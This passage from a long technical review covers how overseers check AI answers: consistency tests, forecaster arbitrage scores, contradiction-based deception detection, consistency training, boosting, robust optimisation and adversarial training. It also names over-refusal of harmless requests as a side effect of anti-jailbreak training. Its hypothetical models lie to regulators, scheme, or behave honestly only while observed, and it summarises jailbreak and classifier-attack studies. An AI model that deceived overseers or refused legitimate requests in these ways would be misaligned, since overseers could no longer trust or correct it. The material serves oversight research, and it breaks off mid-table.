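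The tester can reach this verdict without knowing the right answer, but can't tell from it which answer is wrong. A person had to work out that "neutral" was correct. It was correct because the statement was about a man performing, and the text left open whether he was just playing at home.

The earliest consistency checks on language software that Cho and colleagues found date from 2018. For translation, a tester might replace one noun in a sentence and expect the rest of the translation to stay the same. For a classifier that rates how positive a review is, changing a full stop to an exclamation mark should make the rating stronger. In 2020, Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues built checks like these into CheckList, a toolkit for testing language software.

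Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 papers and ran 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. About 561,000 tests were run, and 18% failed. The failure rate ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the relation, and from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. Newer models would probably fail less often.

The researchers inspected more than 900 of the failures by hand and found that only 62% were real faults. The rest were false alarms. *LLMORPH* (2026), which describes the testing software, reports a false-positive rate between 0% and 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Earlier studies of translation software reported rates from 0% to 57%. The most common cause of false alarms was that the test changed the question too much or too little. For example, a relation that adds spelling mistakes turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile.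 In other cases the software treated two acceptable answers as a contradiction, such as "son" and "successor" for Charles II's relationship to Charles I.

The datasets came with correct answers, so Cho and colleagues could also compare each verdict with the truth. About 37% of the tests started from a question the model had answered wrongly, and nearly three quarters of those tests passed. A model that gets the original question wrong often makes the same mistake on the altered one.

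A failed test also said little about the original answer. The percentages below follow from their figures for each task:

| Task | Original answer wrong when the test passed | Original answer wrong when the test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language inference | 28% | 32% |
| Question answering | 24% | 25% |
| Rating sentiment | 18% | 19% |
| Finding relations between people or things | 86% | 88% |

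The last row overstates the errors, because the dataset lists only one answer even where several may be right. But in every row the two percentages are nearly the same. Most failures came from a mistake on the altered question or from a false alarm. An overseer would therefore have learned almost nothing from a single test about whether to trust a particular answer. The random walk in the previous section gives a guarantee only because its links are exact and its endpoint is likely to be right, and these tests have neither property.

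### Chess positions, forecasts and bail

False alarms are much less of a problem when the relation follows from the rules of a game. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). People can't tell whether a rating is right, but they know that some changes to the position shouldn't affect it.

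| Change to the position | Positions tested | Rating moves by more than 0.05 | Rating moves by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board that has no pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Play the move Leela recommends | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate.

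When Leela examined eight times as many possible continuations, the number of failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search that gradually modified positions to increase the disagreement found up to nine times as many large failures as random sampling did.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for forecasts. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen should add up to 100%, and a forecast of the 100-metre world record shouldn't get slower in later years. GPT-4 badly broke the first rule in 10.9% of cases and rules like the second in 16%. It did worst on Bayes' rule, which requires P(A|B) × P(B) to equal P(B|A) × P(A), and broke it badly in 58.8% of cases, not much better than GPT-3.5's 68.6%.

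Reducing one kind of inconsistency didn't reduce the others. When the researchers told GPT-4 to work out the opposite question and answer both together, its bad failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But its failures on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and those on Bayes' rule didn't change significantly.

In the legal tests, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, based on real criminal records. The researchers then made each record better or worse and asked again. For 78 suspects, only 5%, the model refused bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model did well because each case had only a few features, so it could apply a simple rule. But a consistent rule can still be bad law, since a model that refused bail to everyone would pass all of these tests.

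The results also depended on which part of the input was changed. A second model predicted whether a court case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a randomly chosen fact changed its prediction only when it had rated both outcomes about equally likely, but rewording the fact it weighted most heavily reversed half of its "no violation" predictions.

### Scoring incoherent forecasts as a sure profit

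A forecaster's probabilities are never perfectly consistent, so a tester needs a way to tell small inconsistencies from serious ones. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) measure an inconsistency by how much money a bettor could be certain to make from it. For example, if a forecaster gives each of two parties a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone can bet against both at those odds and profit whoever wins.

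If prices were fixed, the bettor could repeat this forever, so the score uses a market in which each bet moves the price. A bettor who moves the probability of an event from q to p receives ln(p/q) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) dollars if it doesn't, where a negative amount is a loss.

Suppose a model gives a drug a 70% chance of approval in one wording of the question and a 40% chance in another. The bettor's best strategy is to move both probabilities to 55.5%:

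if the drug is approved: ln(0.555/0.7) + ln(0.555/0.4) = −0.2321 + 0.3275 = 0.0954

if it is not: ln(0.445/0.3) + ln(0.445/0.6) = 0.3943 − 0.2989 = 0.0954

The bettor makes about 9.5 cents either way, and this profit is the inconsistency score. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. A forecaster who gives an event a 50% chance and its opposite a 60% chance scores about 0.01. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the tests on opposites that used prediction-market questions.

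They then checked whether consistent forecasters were also accurate. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). With ten kinds of check combined, the betting score correlated at 0.62 with the Brier score on prediction-market questions and at 0.49 on questions made from news articles. A second, statistical measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66.

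The individual checks varied widely in how closely they tracked accuracy. One tests whether a forecaster's probability for P, multiplied by its probability for Q given P, equals its probability for both together. Scores on this check had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on the market questions and 0.71 on the news questions. For the check on opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent forecasters were, if anything, less accurate.

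Part of the correlation arises because better models do better on tests in general. Error rates on a general knowledge test correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The sample of forecasters was also small. Most importantly for an overseer, the correlation is across forecasters, so it may help to choose between two models, but it doesn't show which of a model's forecasts to distrust.

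Making a forecaster more consistent also didn't reliably make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a version of GPT-4o-mini that replaced its forecasts with the bettor's corrected ones, like the 55.5% above. It became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks. They point out that a forecaster could pass several of the checks by answering 50% to everything.

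### When does a contradiction reveal a lie?

Some researchers use contradictions to look for dishonesty as well as mistakes. Psychologists have found that people are more likely to reveal what they believe when a question is easy to answer. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to language models by asking a complex question and then a simpler one that depends on the same fact.

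Wu and colleagues ask a model about invented people who can pass messages along a chain. In one example, Lucy can contact Brenda, Brenda can contact Brandon, and Anna can contact Alice. The model has to say whether Lucy can contact Alice. She can't, because nothing links Brandon to Anna. In the same conversation, the researchers then ask about a shorter stretch across the same gap, such as whether Brandon can contact Anna. If the model wrongly answers yes to the first question and correctly answers no to the second, they count this towards a "deceptive behaviour" score.

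They tested 16 models on chains of 3 to 80 people. For most models, the score rose as the chain got longer, starting at 20 people for stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, and at 5 for the weaker phi-4.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this score can't distinguish a lie from a random guess on a question that was too hard, so they add a "deceptive intention" score, which measures whether a model does better on complete chains than on broken ones, or the reverse. Most of the models they examined closely tended to invent links, while o3-mini tended to deny real ones. The two scores rose together, and Wu and colleagues regard high values on both as strong evidence of deception.

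But an honest, careless model could also score high on both. Suppose it notices a missing link 70% of the time in a chain of 40 people, and 95% of the time when asked about a short stretch, and otherwise assumes the chain is complete. It will be right about every complete chain but only 70% of the broken ones, which gives it a high intention score. If these chances are independent, it will answer the long question wrongly and the short one correctly for 28.5% of broken chains, which gives it a high behaviour score. Both scores would rise as the chains got longer and the gaps became harder to notice. The model would never say anything it believed to be false, and it has no obvious reason to lie about which invented people can contact each other.

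Contradictions can have other innocent causes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a test in which a model plays a secret agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. In another experiment, they told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini maintained this so firmly under questioning that they think the prompt had changed what it believed about itself.

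Following instructions too literally can also look like lying. One prompt told the model to reply with a single letter and added that the right answer would help the user build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter, then explained that the error was deliberate. A test that scored only the letter would have counted this as deception, even though the model had told the user that the answer was wrong.

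To rule out such explanations, Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation in small ways and seeing how the answers change. In the drug trial, an overseer could vary whether the company or a regulator will read the answer. If the model makes mistakes in the drug's favour only when a regulator will read the answer, and makes them as often on easy calculations as on hard ones, lack of ability is a poor explanation. Even this wouldn't prove that the model meant to mislead anyone, since training can leave a model with a habit of favouring the drug when writing for regulators.

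Finding no contradiction proves even less. Smith and colleagues note that questioning may be unreliable precisely when a model is keeping up a lie, and the human simulator in the diamond-guarding example would give consistent false answers by default.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Developers can also train models not to contradict themselves. In consistency training, a model learns to give the same answer to two versions of a prompt, usually without anyone labelling the right answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, used it against sycophancy, where a model agrees with whatever the user seems to believe, and against jailbreaks, which often put a harmful request inside something else, such as a role-playing game.

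Both problems involve a clean prompt, which the model handles well, and a version of it with misleading text added. The simpler of the two methods records the model's answer to the clean prompt and trains the model to give the same answer to the altered prompt. The other trains the model so that its internal activations on the altered prompt match those on the clean one.

Training Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers cut the success rate of jailbreaks on one benchmark from 67.8% to 2.9%, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests that looked dangerous. Averaged over two benchmarks for each measure, 5.7% of jailbreaks succeeded and the model answered 75.5% of the harmless requests. Training on activations had smaller effects, with 38.1% of jailbreaks succeeding and 88.3% of the harmless requests answered.

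The two methods worked about equally well against sycophancy. After training on activations, Gemma 2 2B resisted a user's wrong suggestion on 64% of questions, up from 49%. Scores on ordinary questions didn't fall, and some larger models improved slightly. Later work, such as *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), applies the idea to other parts of the network and to other attacks.

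A model trained for consistency may learn to ignore users' hints without learning which hints are wrong. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four consistency methods. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. The hints in training came before the answer options, and the training usually worked much less well when they came after. A test that used only wrong hints placed before the options would have missed both problems.

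The bigger danger is that the clean answer is itself bad. Irpan and colleagues warn that their methods could train a model to be consistently unsafe. In the jailbreak experiments, they avoided this by keeping only harmful requests that the model had refused when asked directly. But an overseer has to recognise bad answers to apply such a filter, and consistency checks were supposed to make that unnecessary.

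Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied what happens when the model starts out misaligned. They deliberately gave 108 open models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training. For the two methods that Irpan and colleagues used, the average changes in the rate of bad behaviour, in percentage points, were:

| Fault | Training on answers | Training on activations |
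|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Broad misbehaviour learned from narrow bad examples | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The sycophantic models would agree, for example, that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8, when it is 6. Africa and Mani explain that these models were often sycophantic even on the clean prompts, so training copied the fault instead of removing it. Across all seven methods, sycophancy fell in only 25% of runs. It rose mainly in base models, while instruction-tuned models barely changed on average.

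Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary with the prompt and strengthens those that don't. Sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of praise and agreement, while attempts to exploit the scoring differed widely. But consistency between answers may not explain all the improvements. When they trained four of the models on single answers each model had generated, without comparing or selecting any, exploitation of the scoring and broad misbehaviour also fell in most runs, and sycophancy didn't rise.

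They didn't test models that scheme against their developers, but they expect scheming to be a coherent fault, like sycophancy. In that case, consistency training could make it worse. Suppose a model tells a company that its conclusion about a drug follows from the data, but tells a regulator that it doesn't. The overseer can tell from the contradiction that something is wrong. If training rewards only agreement, the model can get the full reward by giving the regulator the same false answer it gave the company, and the overseer no longer has a contradiction to notice.

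An overseer can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training. The experiments on forecasters suggest this could work, since improving a model on one check usually did not fix its failures on others. Paleka and colleagues also suggest having a second AI invent new checks that the model seems likely to fail. If developers keep retraining the model until it also passes the reserved checks, those checks stop being independent evidence.

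### What a pass is worth

Checks take little compute to run, typically two or three calls to the model per question, but somebody has to write the relations. Language models now do much of this work, and they introduce errors. Paleka and colleagues had GPT-4o combine forecasting questions and used another model call to reject combinations that didn't fit the rule. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to rewrite questions and also tested it on the rewritten questions. A dishonest model that writes its own checks could choose ones it can pass.

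Many relations apply to only a few inputs. For example, the rule about rotating a chessboard requires a position without pawns, which is rare in master-level games. The easiest check to apply to almost any question is whether a paraphrase gets the same answer, but a model can pass it by telling the same lie each time.

Sometimes even a judgment can be checked against a more demanding relation. In the drug trial, the overseer could ask whether it would have been reasonable to exclude patients with chest pain from the placebo group. A model that defends the exclusion only when it helps the drug is applying a double standard, unless some medical difference between the groups justifies treating them differently. But a dishonest model that expects this check can pass it with just one more false answer.

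If a relation is exact, a single failure proves that at least one answer is wrong. Thousands of passes on random tests give only an average-case guarantee that answers agree, which doesn't limit how many of them are false. Random tests can also miss rare failures. Leela's rating changed by more than 0.5 after about one forced move in 10,000, and 3,000 random tests would miss a failure that rare about 74% of the time.

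## Can reweighted training protect every question?

Ordinary training tends to leave rare failures uncorrected because they barely affect average accuracy. Adversarial reweighting is meant to fix this by repeatedly training the model with more weight on the questions it gets wrong.

### A game between a learner and an opponent

Take a list of m questions. A learner chooses a model M, and an opponent who knows M gives the questions weights p₁, …, pₘ that add up to 1. The learner pays the weighted average of M's losses, where the loss on a question is 1 if M gets it wrong and 0 if M gets it right. The learner's goal is called the minimax objective:

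min over M, max over p: p₁·loss₁(M) + … + pₘ·lossₘ(M)

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the question with the largest loss. The learner is therefore minimising the largest loss on any single question, as Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) point out in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*. For one deterministic model, this loss is 1 if the model gets any question on the list wrong, and 0 otherwise.

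The learner can do better by choosing among several models at random. Suppose there are three questions and three models, each wrong about a different question. If the learner always uses the same model, the opponent can always choose the question that model gets wrong. But if the learner picks a model at random, the answer to each question is wrong only a third of the time, and a majority vote of the three models is always right.

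Von Neumann's minimax theorem generalizes this. If for every choice of weights some model has a weighted error of at most 10%, then one fixed lottery over models gets each question wrong with probability at most 10%. *Solving One of Many Instances Is Almost as Hard as Solving One* (2026) uses the theorem in this form to turn success on every distribution into success at every point. The lottery gives a per-question guarantee in the sense defined at the start, with the probability taken over the overseer's random choice of which model to ask.

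### Boosting

The theorem shows that a good lottery exists but not how to find it. In *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, Freund and Schapire (1996) find one by playing the game repeatedly. Their best-known algorithm, AdaBoost, comes from *A Decision-Theoretic Generalization of On-Line Learning and an Application to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1997). For yes-or-no questions it works like this:

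1. Give all m questions equal weight and train a model.
2. Add up the weight of the questions the model gets wrong, and call the total e. Multiply the weight of every question it gets right by e/(1 − e), then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1.
3. Train another model with the new weights, and continue for T rounds.
4. Answer each question by a vote of all T models, in which a model's vote counts for ln((1 − e)/e).

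Suppose the list has a million questions and the first model gets 10% of them wrong. The weights of the other 900,000 shrink to a ninth of what they were, so the 100,000 wrong ones carry half the total weight. If the second model also has a 10% error under the new weights, it gets at most 20,000 of those 100,000 wrong.

If every model's weighted error is at most 1/2 − γ, the vote is wrong on at most a fraction exp(−2γ²T) of the list. Once this is below 1/m, the vote can't be wrong on even one question. That happens when

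T > ln(m) / (2γ²)

For a million questions and an error of 10% on every reweighting, γ is 0.4 and the formula gives 13.82/0.32 = 43.2, so 44 rounds are enough.

The proof is short when the error is 10% in every round. Without the rescaling, the weights only shrink, and each round cuts the total weight to 0.1 + 0.9/9 = 0.2 of what it was. The vote can be wrong only on a question that at least half the models got wrong. Such a question lost weight in at most half the rounds, so after T rounds it keeps at least (1/9)^(T/2) = (1/3)^T of its starting weight. Such questions therefore make up at most 0.2^T / (1/3)^T = 0.6^T of the list. This falls below one in a million after 28 rounds, so 44 is more than the overseer needs.

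Boosting is a worst-case to average-case reduction. Each round of training only needs a low average error under its own weights, yet the final vote is certain to be right on every listed question. Unlike a self-corrector, boosting needs no algebraic structure in the questions. The main weakness of voting over paraphrases is that the errors can coincide. Boosting avoids this because the reweighting forces later models to be right where earlier ones were wrong.

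### If some questions stay hard

Training may fail to reach the required error under some weights. The hard-core lemma, which Russell Impagliazzo proved in 1995, describes what must then be true of the questions. Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues (2024) explain it in *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting*. Suppose every circuit of size s gets a yes-or-no function wrong on at least 1% of inputs. Different circuits may fail on different inputs, but by the lemma there is still one fixed set, containing a constant fraction of all inputs, on which every sufficiently small circuit does barely better than guessing. Any circuit smaller than s by a factor of about 1/γ², ignoring constants, is right on at most a fraction 1/2 + γ of that set.

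The proof uses boosting. If there were no such set, for every large set of inputs, some small circuit would do better than guessing. Boosting could combine about 1/γ² of these circuits into one of size s that is right on more than 99% of inputs, which contradicts the assumption. According to *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* (2026), Klivans and Servedio recognised Impagliazzo's argument as a boosting procedure, and Impagliazzo's paper also includes a proof by Noam Nisan that uses the minimax theorem.

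Blanc and colleagues prove that the loss in size is unavoidable, and Kumar's *Most Juntas Saturate the Hardcore Lemma* (2025) gives a simpler proof for almost all settings of interest. With γ = 0.1, the lemma covers only circuits roughly a hundred times smaller than the one that failed.

For an overseer, the lemma means that if no model of a given size can avoid errors, then much smaller models all struggle on the same block of questions, and giving that block more weight won't help them. But the lemma doesn't identify the block. It also concerns what circuits can compute, so it doesn't apply to a model that could answer honestly but doesn't.

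### What boosting asks of an overseer

To adjust the weights, an overseer must know the right answer to every question on the list. But an overseer who has a million right answers can look them up without training 44 models. The vote is useful only for questions that are not on the list, and its per-question guarantee doesn't cover those. Freund and Schapire note that in practice the booster has labels only for a training set, and they use standard learning theory to bound the error beyond it, which gives only an average-case guarantee.

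Removing the last few errors on the list can still reduce errors on questions outside it. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler describe a problem in which one simple rule is right about all the typical inputs and wrong about all the rare ones, while another is right about both. A learner that stops at a low average error may learn the first rule, but one that must get every listed input right can't if the list contains even one rare input. Such training would help an overseer if all dishonest answers about drug trials had a common cause, but much less if the model lied about one particular trial.

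Wrong labels are a more serious problem in reweighted training than in ordinary training. Suppose a model answers all million questions correctly, but people have mislabelled 10,000 of them. Its measured error is then 1%. After one round of reweighting, those 10,000 questions carry half the weight. To get its weighted error down to 10%, the next model has to repeat at least 8,000 of the human mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler warn that even one outlier can make the solution to the minimax problem meaningless.

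Smooth boosting reduces this danger by limiting how much weight any question can get. If the limit is 100 times the original weight, the opponent can't concentrate on fewer than 1% of the questions, so the guarantee stops at about 99% accuracy. The algorithm can't distinguish wrong labels from dangerous questions, so the limit that protects the learner from a few wrong labels also leaves a few dangerous questions unprotected. Blanc and colleagues prove that smooth boosting can also require about 1/γ² times as many examples as a single round of training.

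Even with perfect labels, the model has to learn under every set of weights that boosting produces, including weights concentrated on questions where it would lie. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) calls this kind of assumption strong. If training fails to remove the lies, the overseer will notice because the weighted error will stay high. But it would miss a model that answers honestly during training and lies later, since the proof assumes that each model is a fixed function.

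The threshold of one half is also harder to use when there are more than two possible answers. Freund and Schapire give an example with the labels 0, 1 and 2, where a 2 is easy to recognise but a 0 is hard to tell from a 1. A model that recognises every 2 and otherwise guesses between 0 and 1 is right at least half the time under any weights, much better than the one third expected from pure guessing. But boosting cannot teach it to tell 0 from 1.

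### One model with one set of weights

Developers usually want one model rather than 44. As with any average-case guarantee, if a deterministic model's error is at most ε under one set of weights, only its answers to questions with a weight greater than ε are guaranteed to be correct. The weights add up to 1, so there must be fewer than 1/ε such questions. At an error rate of 0.1%, the guarantee covers fewer than 1,000 questions, however the developer chooses the weights.

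Suppose the developer puts half the weight on 400 questions about a drug trial and spreads the rest evenly over the other 999,600. Each trial question then has a weight of 0.125%, so the model can't get any of them wrong without its weighted error rate exceeding 0.1%. But it could be wrong about 1,999 of the other questions, compared with 1,000 under equal weights. If the developer had instead put half the weight on 1,000 trial questions, each would have a weight of 0.05%, and the model could be wrong about two of them.

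*Neural Interactive Proofs* proves that low average loss ensures low worst-case loss if the training data reveal the worst case well enough and the trained model is robust enough. The paper presents this result only as an indication of what such a guarantee would need, because it describes optimising for the worst case as intractable in very complex real-world settings.

### Giving the opponent less freedom

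In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the opponent can choose only from a limited set of distributions, often those within some distance of the training distribution. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is ln(1/q) when all the weight moves onto a fraction q of equally likely questions. A limit of 1 therefore lets the opponent put all the weight on 37% of the questions, but no fewer. Putting it all on one question in a million requires a limit of 13.8. The learner is then minimising the maximal loss again, and a single wrong label can dominate the objective.

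Group DRO instead has the developer use prior knowledge to sort the training examples into groups. The learner then minimises the average loss on the group where that loss is highest. This gives an average-case guarantee for each group. If one group is questions about drug trials, the model can't do badly on them on average, but it can still lie about one trial.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) tested group DRO on the Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CelebA datasets in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. In Waterbirds, most of the waterbirds appear in front of water, so a model can score well by using the background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction, and the small groups are the exceptions. In CelebA, the task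 is to recognise hair colour, and few of the examples are blond men.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on new examples from the worst group:

| Dataset | Full training, ordinary | Full training, group DRO | Stopped early, ordinary | Stopped early, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

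After full training, when the networks fitted nearly all their training examples, group DRO made almost no difference on two of the three datasets. It helped much more when training stopped early, raising worst-group accuracy by 26, 47 and 12 points over the better result from ordinary training, whether full or stopped early. Average accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points lower than with ordinary training that also stopped early. These early-stopped group DRO models still misclassified about 12–22% of new examples in their worst group.

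### Why the weights stop mattering

If a model can't fit all its training examples, the weights affect which ones it gets right. But a large network can often fit them all, and once every loss is near zero, multiplying the losses by different weights changes little.

Byrd and Lipton (2018) demonstrated this in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that ranged from 256 to 1 in favour of one animal to 256 to 1 in favour of the other. The weights had a strong effect early in training, but it had mostly disappeared after 1,000 passes through the data. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed. Models that differed only in their random starting point agreed slightly less, at 78%. The effect also faded when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases.

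*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) pointed out that such demonstrations had all used losses like cross-entropy, which shrink exponentially as a model grows more confident. Zhai, Dan and colleagues then proved a similar result for squared loss in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022). The idea is simplest for a linear model with more parameters than training examples. Each training step adds a multiple of each example's input to the parameters, and the weights affect only the size of those multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one combination of them fits all the labels. Every weighting that drives the training loss to zero therefore produces the same model, even if the weights change during training. Zhai and colleagues extend this result to very wide neural networks.

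This doesn't contradict the theorem about boosting. A network that fits every label is already right on the whole list, so taking a vote can't improve its accuracy there. The remaining errors are on new questions, and reweighting the old ones no longer has much effect on those.

Regularisation, which stops a network from fitting its training data too closely, can restore the weights' influence. If the network can't fit every example, the weights affect which ones it fits poorly. Sagawa and colleagues got large gains on the image datasets with a strong penalty on large parameters, though not on MultiNLI. Zhai and colleagues prove that a penalty doesn't help if it is too weak to noticeably lower training performance. Byrd and Lipton found that a penalty restored some of the weights' effect, while dropout, another common form of regularisation, did not. They object that a developer who wants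 a certain weighting then has to get it by adjusting the penalty, which seems unrelated to the weights.

Regularisation also doesn't ensure that small groups generalise as well as large ones. In one regularised Waterbirds model, accuracy fell by 15.4 points from training to test data in the smallest group, but by only 1.0 point in the largest.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why stopping early helps. They trained a network on two digits with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. With equal weights, it learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40 but the rare ones only at step 183. With more weight on the rare digits, it made balanced progress on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, if common classes have R times as many examples as rare ones, the network takes about √R times as long to tell the rare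 ones apart. Suitable weights roughly cancel this delay, but training eventually reaches the same solution with or without them.

### Reweighting in language models

For language models, recent studies disagree even about which examples deserve more weight. *DataFlex* (2026) cites work in which giving more weight to examples with a higher loss improved training. But *DomainPilot* (2026) warns that a high loss can mean that a text is new to the model, full of errors, from a difficult subject or just short. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) does the opposite of adversarial reweighting by favouring subjects with a low loss, so a subject with four times the loss gets half the weight. In its test on a mixture of general knowledge and mathematics, this did about as well as a good fixed ratio that took a series of trial runs to find. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025)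 also favours easy examples, to preserve what a model already knows.

These studies show that a high loss is ambiguous. Loss is an even worse guide to dishonesty, since a lie that matches a mistaken label has a low loss. The studies are mostly about efficient learning and average performance, so they don't show that favouring easy examples would protect rare questions.

Developers have also applied DRO to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) tried to protect a model against changes in its users' preferences, for instance when new users live elsewhere. Their two methods, which measure distance between distributions differently, substantially improved alignment when preferences shifted. According to *TPO*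 (2026), existing robust methods deal with only one kind of shift or with uncertainty as a whole. Its method combines protection against changes in the mix of users, the prompts and the preferences.

All of this protects only average performance when the population of questions or users changes, not performance on every question. Giving the opponent more freedom has a downside here too. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that DRO often makes models overly conservative and less confident, and that focusing too much on the worst case can lower overall performance.

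The clearest gains come from mathematical reasoning, where a program can check the answers. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted problems into groups by how often a model had solved them in eight recent attempts. During training, they gave more weight to groups with a high average loss and moved problems between groups as the model improved.

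They trained three Qwen3 models. The share of benchmark problems that a model solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for the one with 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for the one with 8 billion. Average accuracy also rose for all three models on all six benchmarks, so there was no sign of the trade-off that Sagawa and colleagues had found. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they may be somewhat inflated.

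The worst cases improved much less than a per-question guarantee would require. In a smaller experiment, accuracy on the worst group rose only from 33.9% to 39.6%. When the smallest of the three main models finished training, about 45% of its training problems were still in the lowest group, which it solved less than 10% of the time even with eight attempts.

Early in training, the weights favoured problems that the models could already solve some of the time over those they almost never solved. This is partly because the training method has the model attempt each problem four times, then reinforces the attempts that scored better than the average of the four. If all four fail, they have the same score, so the method has nothing to reinforce, however large the problem's weight is.

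The same would happen with a model that tells one lie every time. Suppose it always says that the company's conclusion about its drug follows from the data. None of its four answers is honest, so this kind of training can't reward honesty on that question, however much weight the question gets. The overseer would have to supply an honest answer for the model to learn from, and would therefore need to know that answer already.

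## How are the inputs most likely to fail found?

Reweighting only helps with questions the overseer already has. To correct a rare failure, the overseer must first find it, and random sampling is slow. If a model fails on one question in a million, the overseer needs about 3 million random questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the overseer draws questions from a distribution on which the model fails 1% of the time, about 300 are enough. Statisticians call such a distribution a proposal.

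### Recovering the original rate

A failure rate of 1% under the proposal doesn't tell the overseer how often the model fails in ordinary use. Importance sampling recovers that rate by weighting each failure. Write μ(x) for the probability of question x in ordinary use and q(x) for its probability under the proposal. Then:

failure rate under μ = average over x from q of [ μ(x)/q(x) · fail(x) ]

Here fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. Suppose the proposal makes every failing question 10,000 times as likely as it is in ordinary use. An overseer who draws 300 questions and finds three failures counts each as 1/10,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate in ordinary use is then 3/(300 × 10,000), or one in a million.

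The formula requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the model can fail. Suppose half the failures concern drug trials and half concern security holes in code, but the proposal contains only questions about drug trials. The estimate then converges to half the true rate, and drawing more questions won't reveal the error.

A proposal that almost never draws from the missing region is little better than one that never does. Suppose a failing question about code comes up once in 2 million questions in ordinary use, but the proposal draws one only once in a billion. Each such failure then counts as 500. The estimate is still right on average, but only because of a tiny chance of a huge overestimate. A sample of 300 questions has about a one in 3 million chance of including such a failure, and including one would push the estimated failure rate to 167%.

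One precaution is to draw half the questions from ordinary use. No weight can then exceed 2, but if the proposal missed some failures, the overseer finds them only half as fast as it would with plain sampling.

### Where the proposals come from

People can try to break the model themselves. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of adversarial training, which means finding inputs on which a model fails and then training it on them. A language model added one sentence to a short piece of fiction, and a classifier had to block any sentence that introduced an injury. Blocking a harmless sentence was acceptable, but letting an injury through counted as a catastrophe. Human attackers, with two kinds of automated help, looked for injuries the classifier would miss.

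The researchers attacked the classifier in three rounds and retrained it after each. Contractors first wrote attacks by hand. GPT-3 then paraphrased those attacks, and the researchers kept the versions that got past the classifier. In the last round, contractors used a tool that calculated the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to each word. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

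| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
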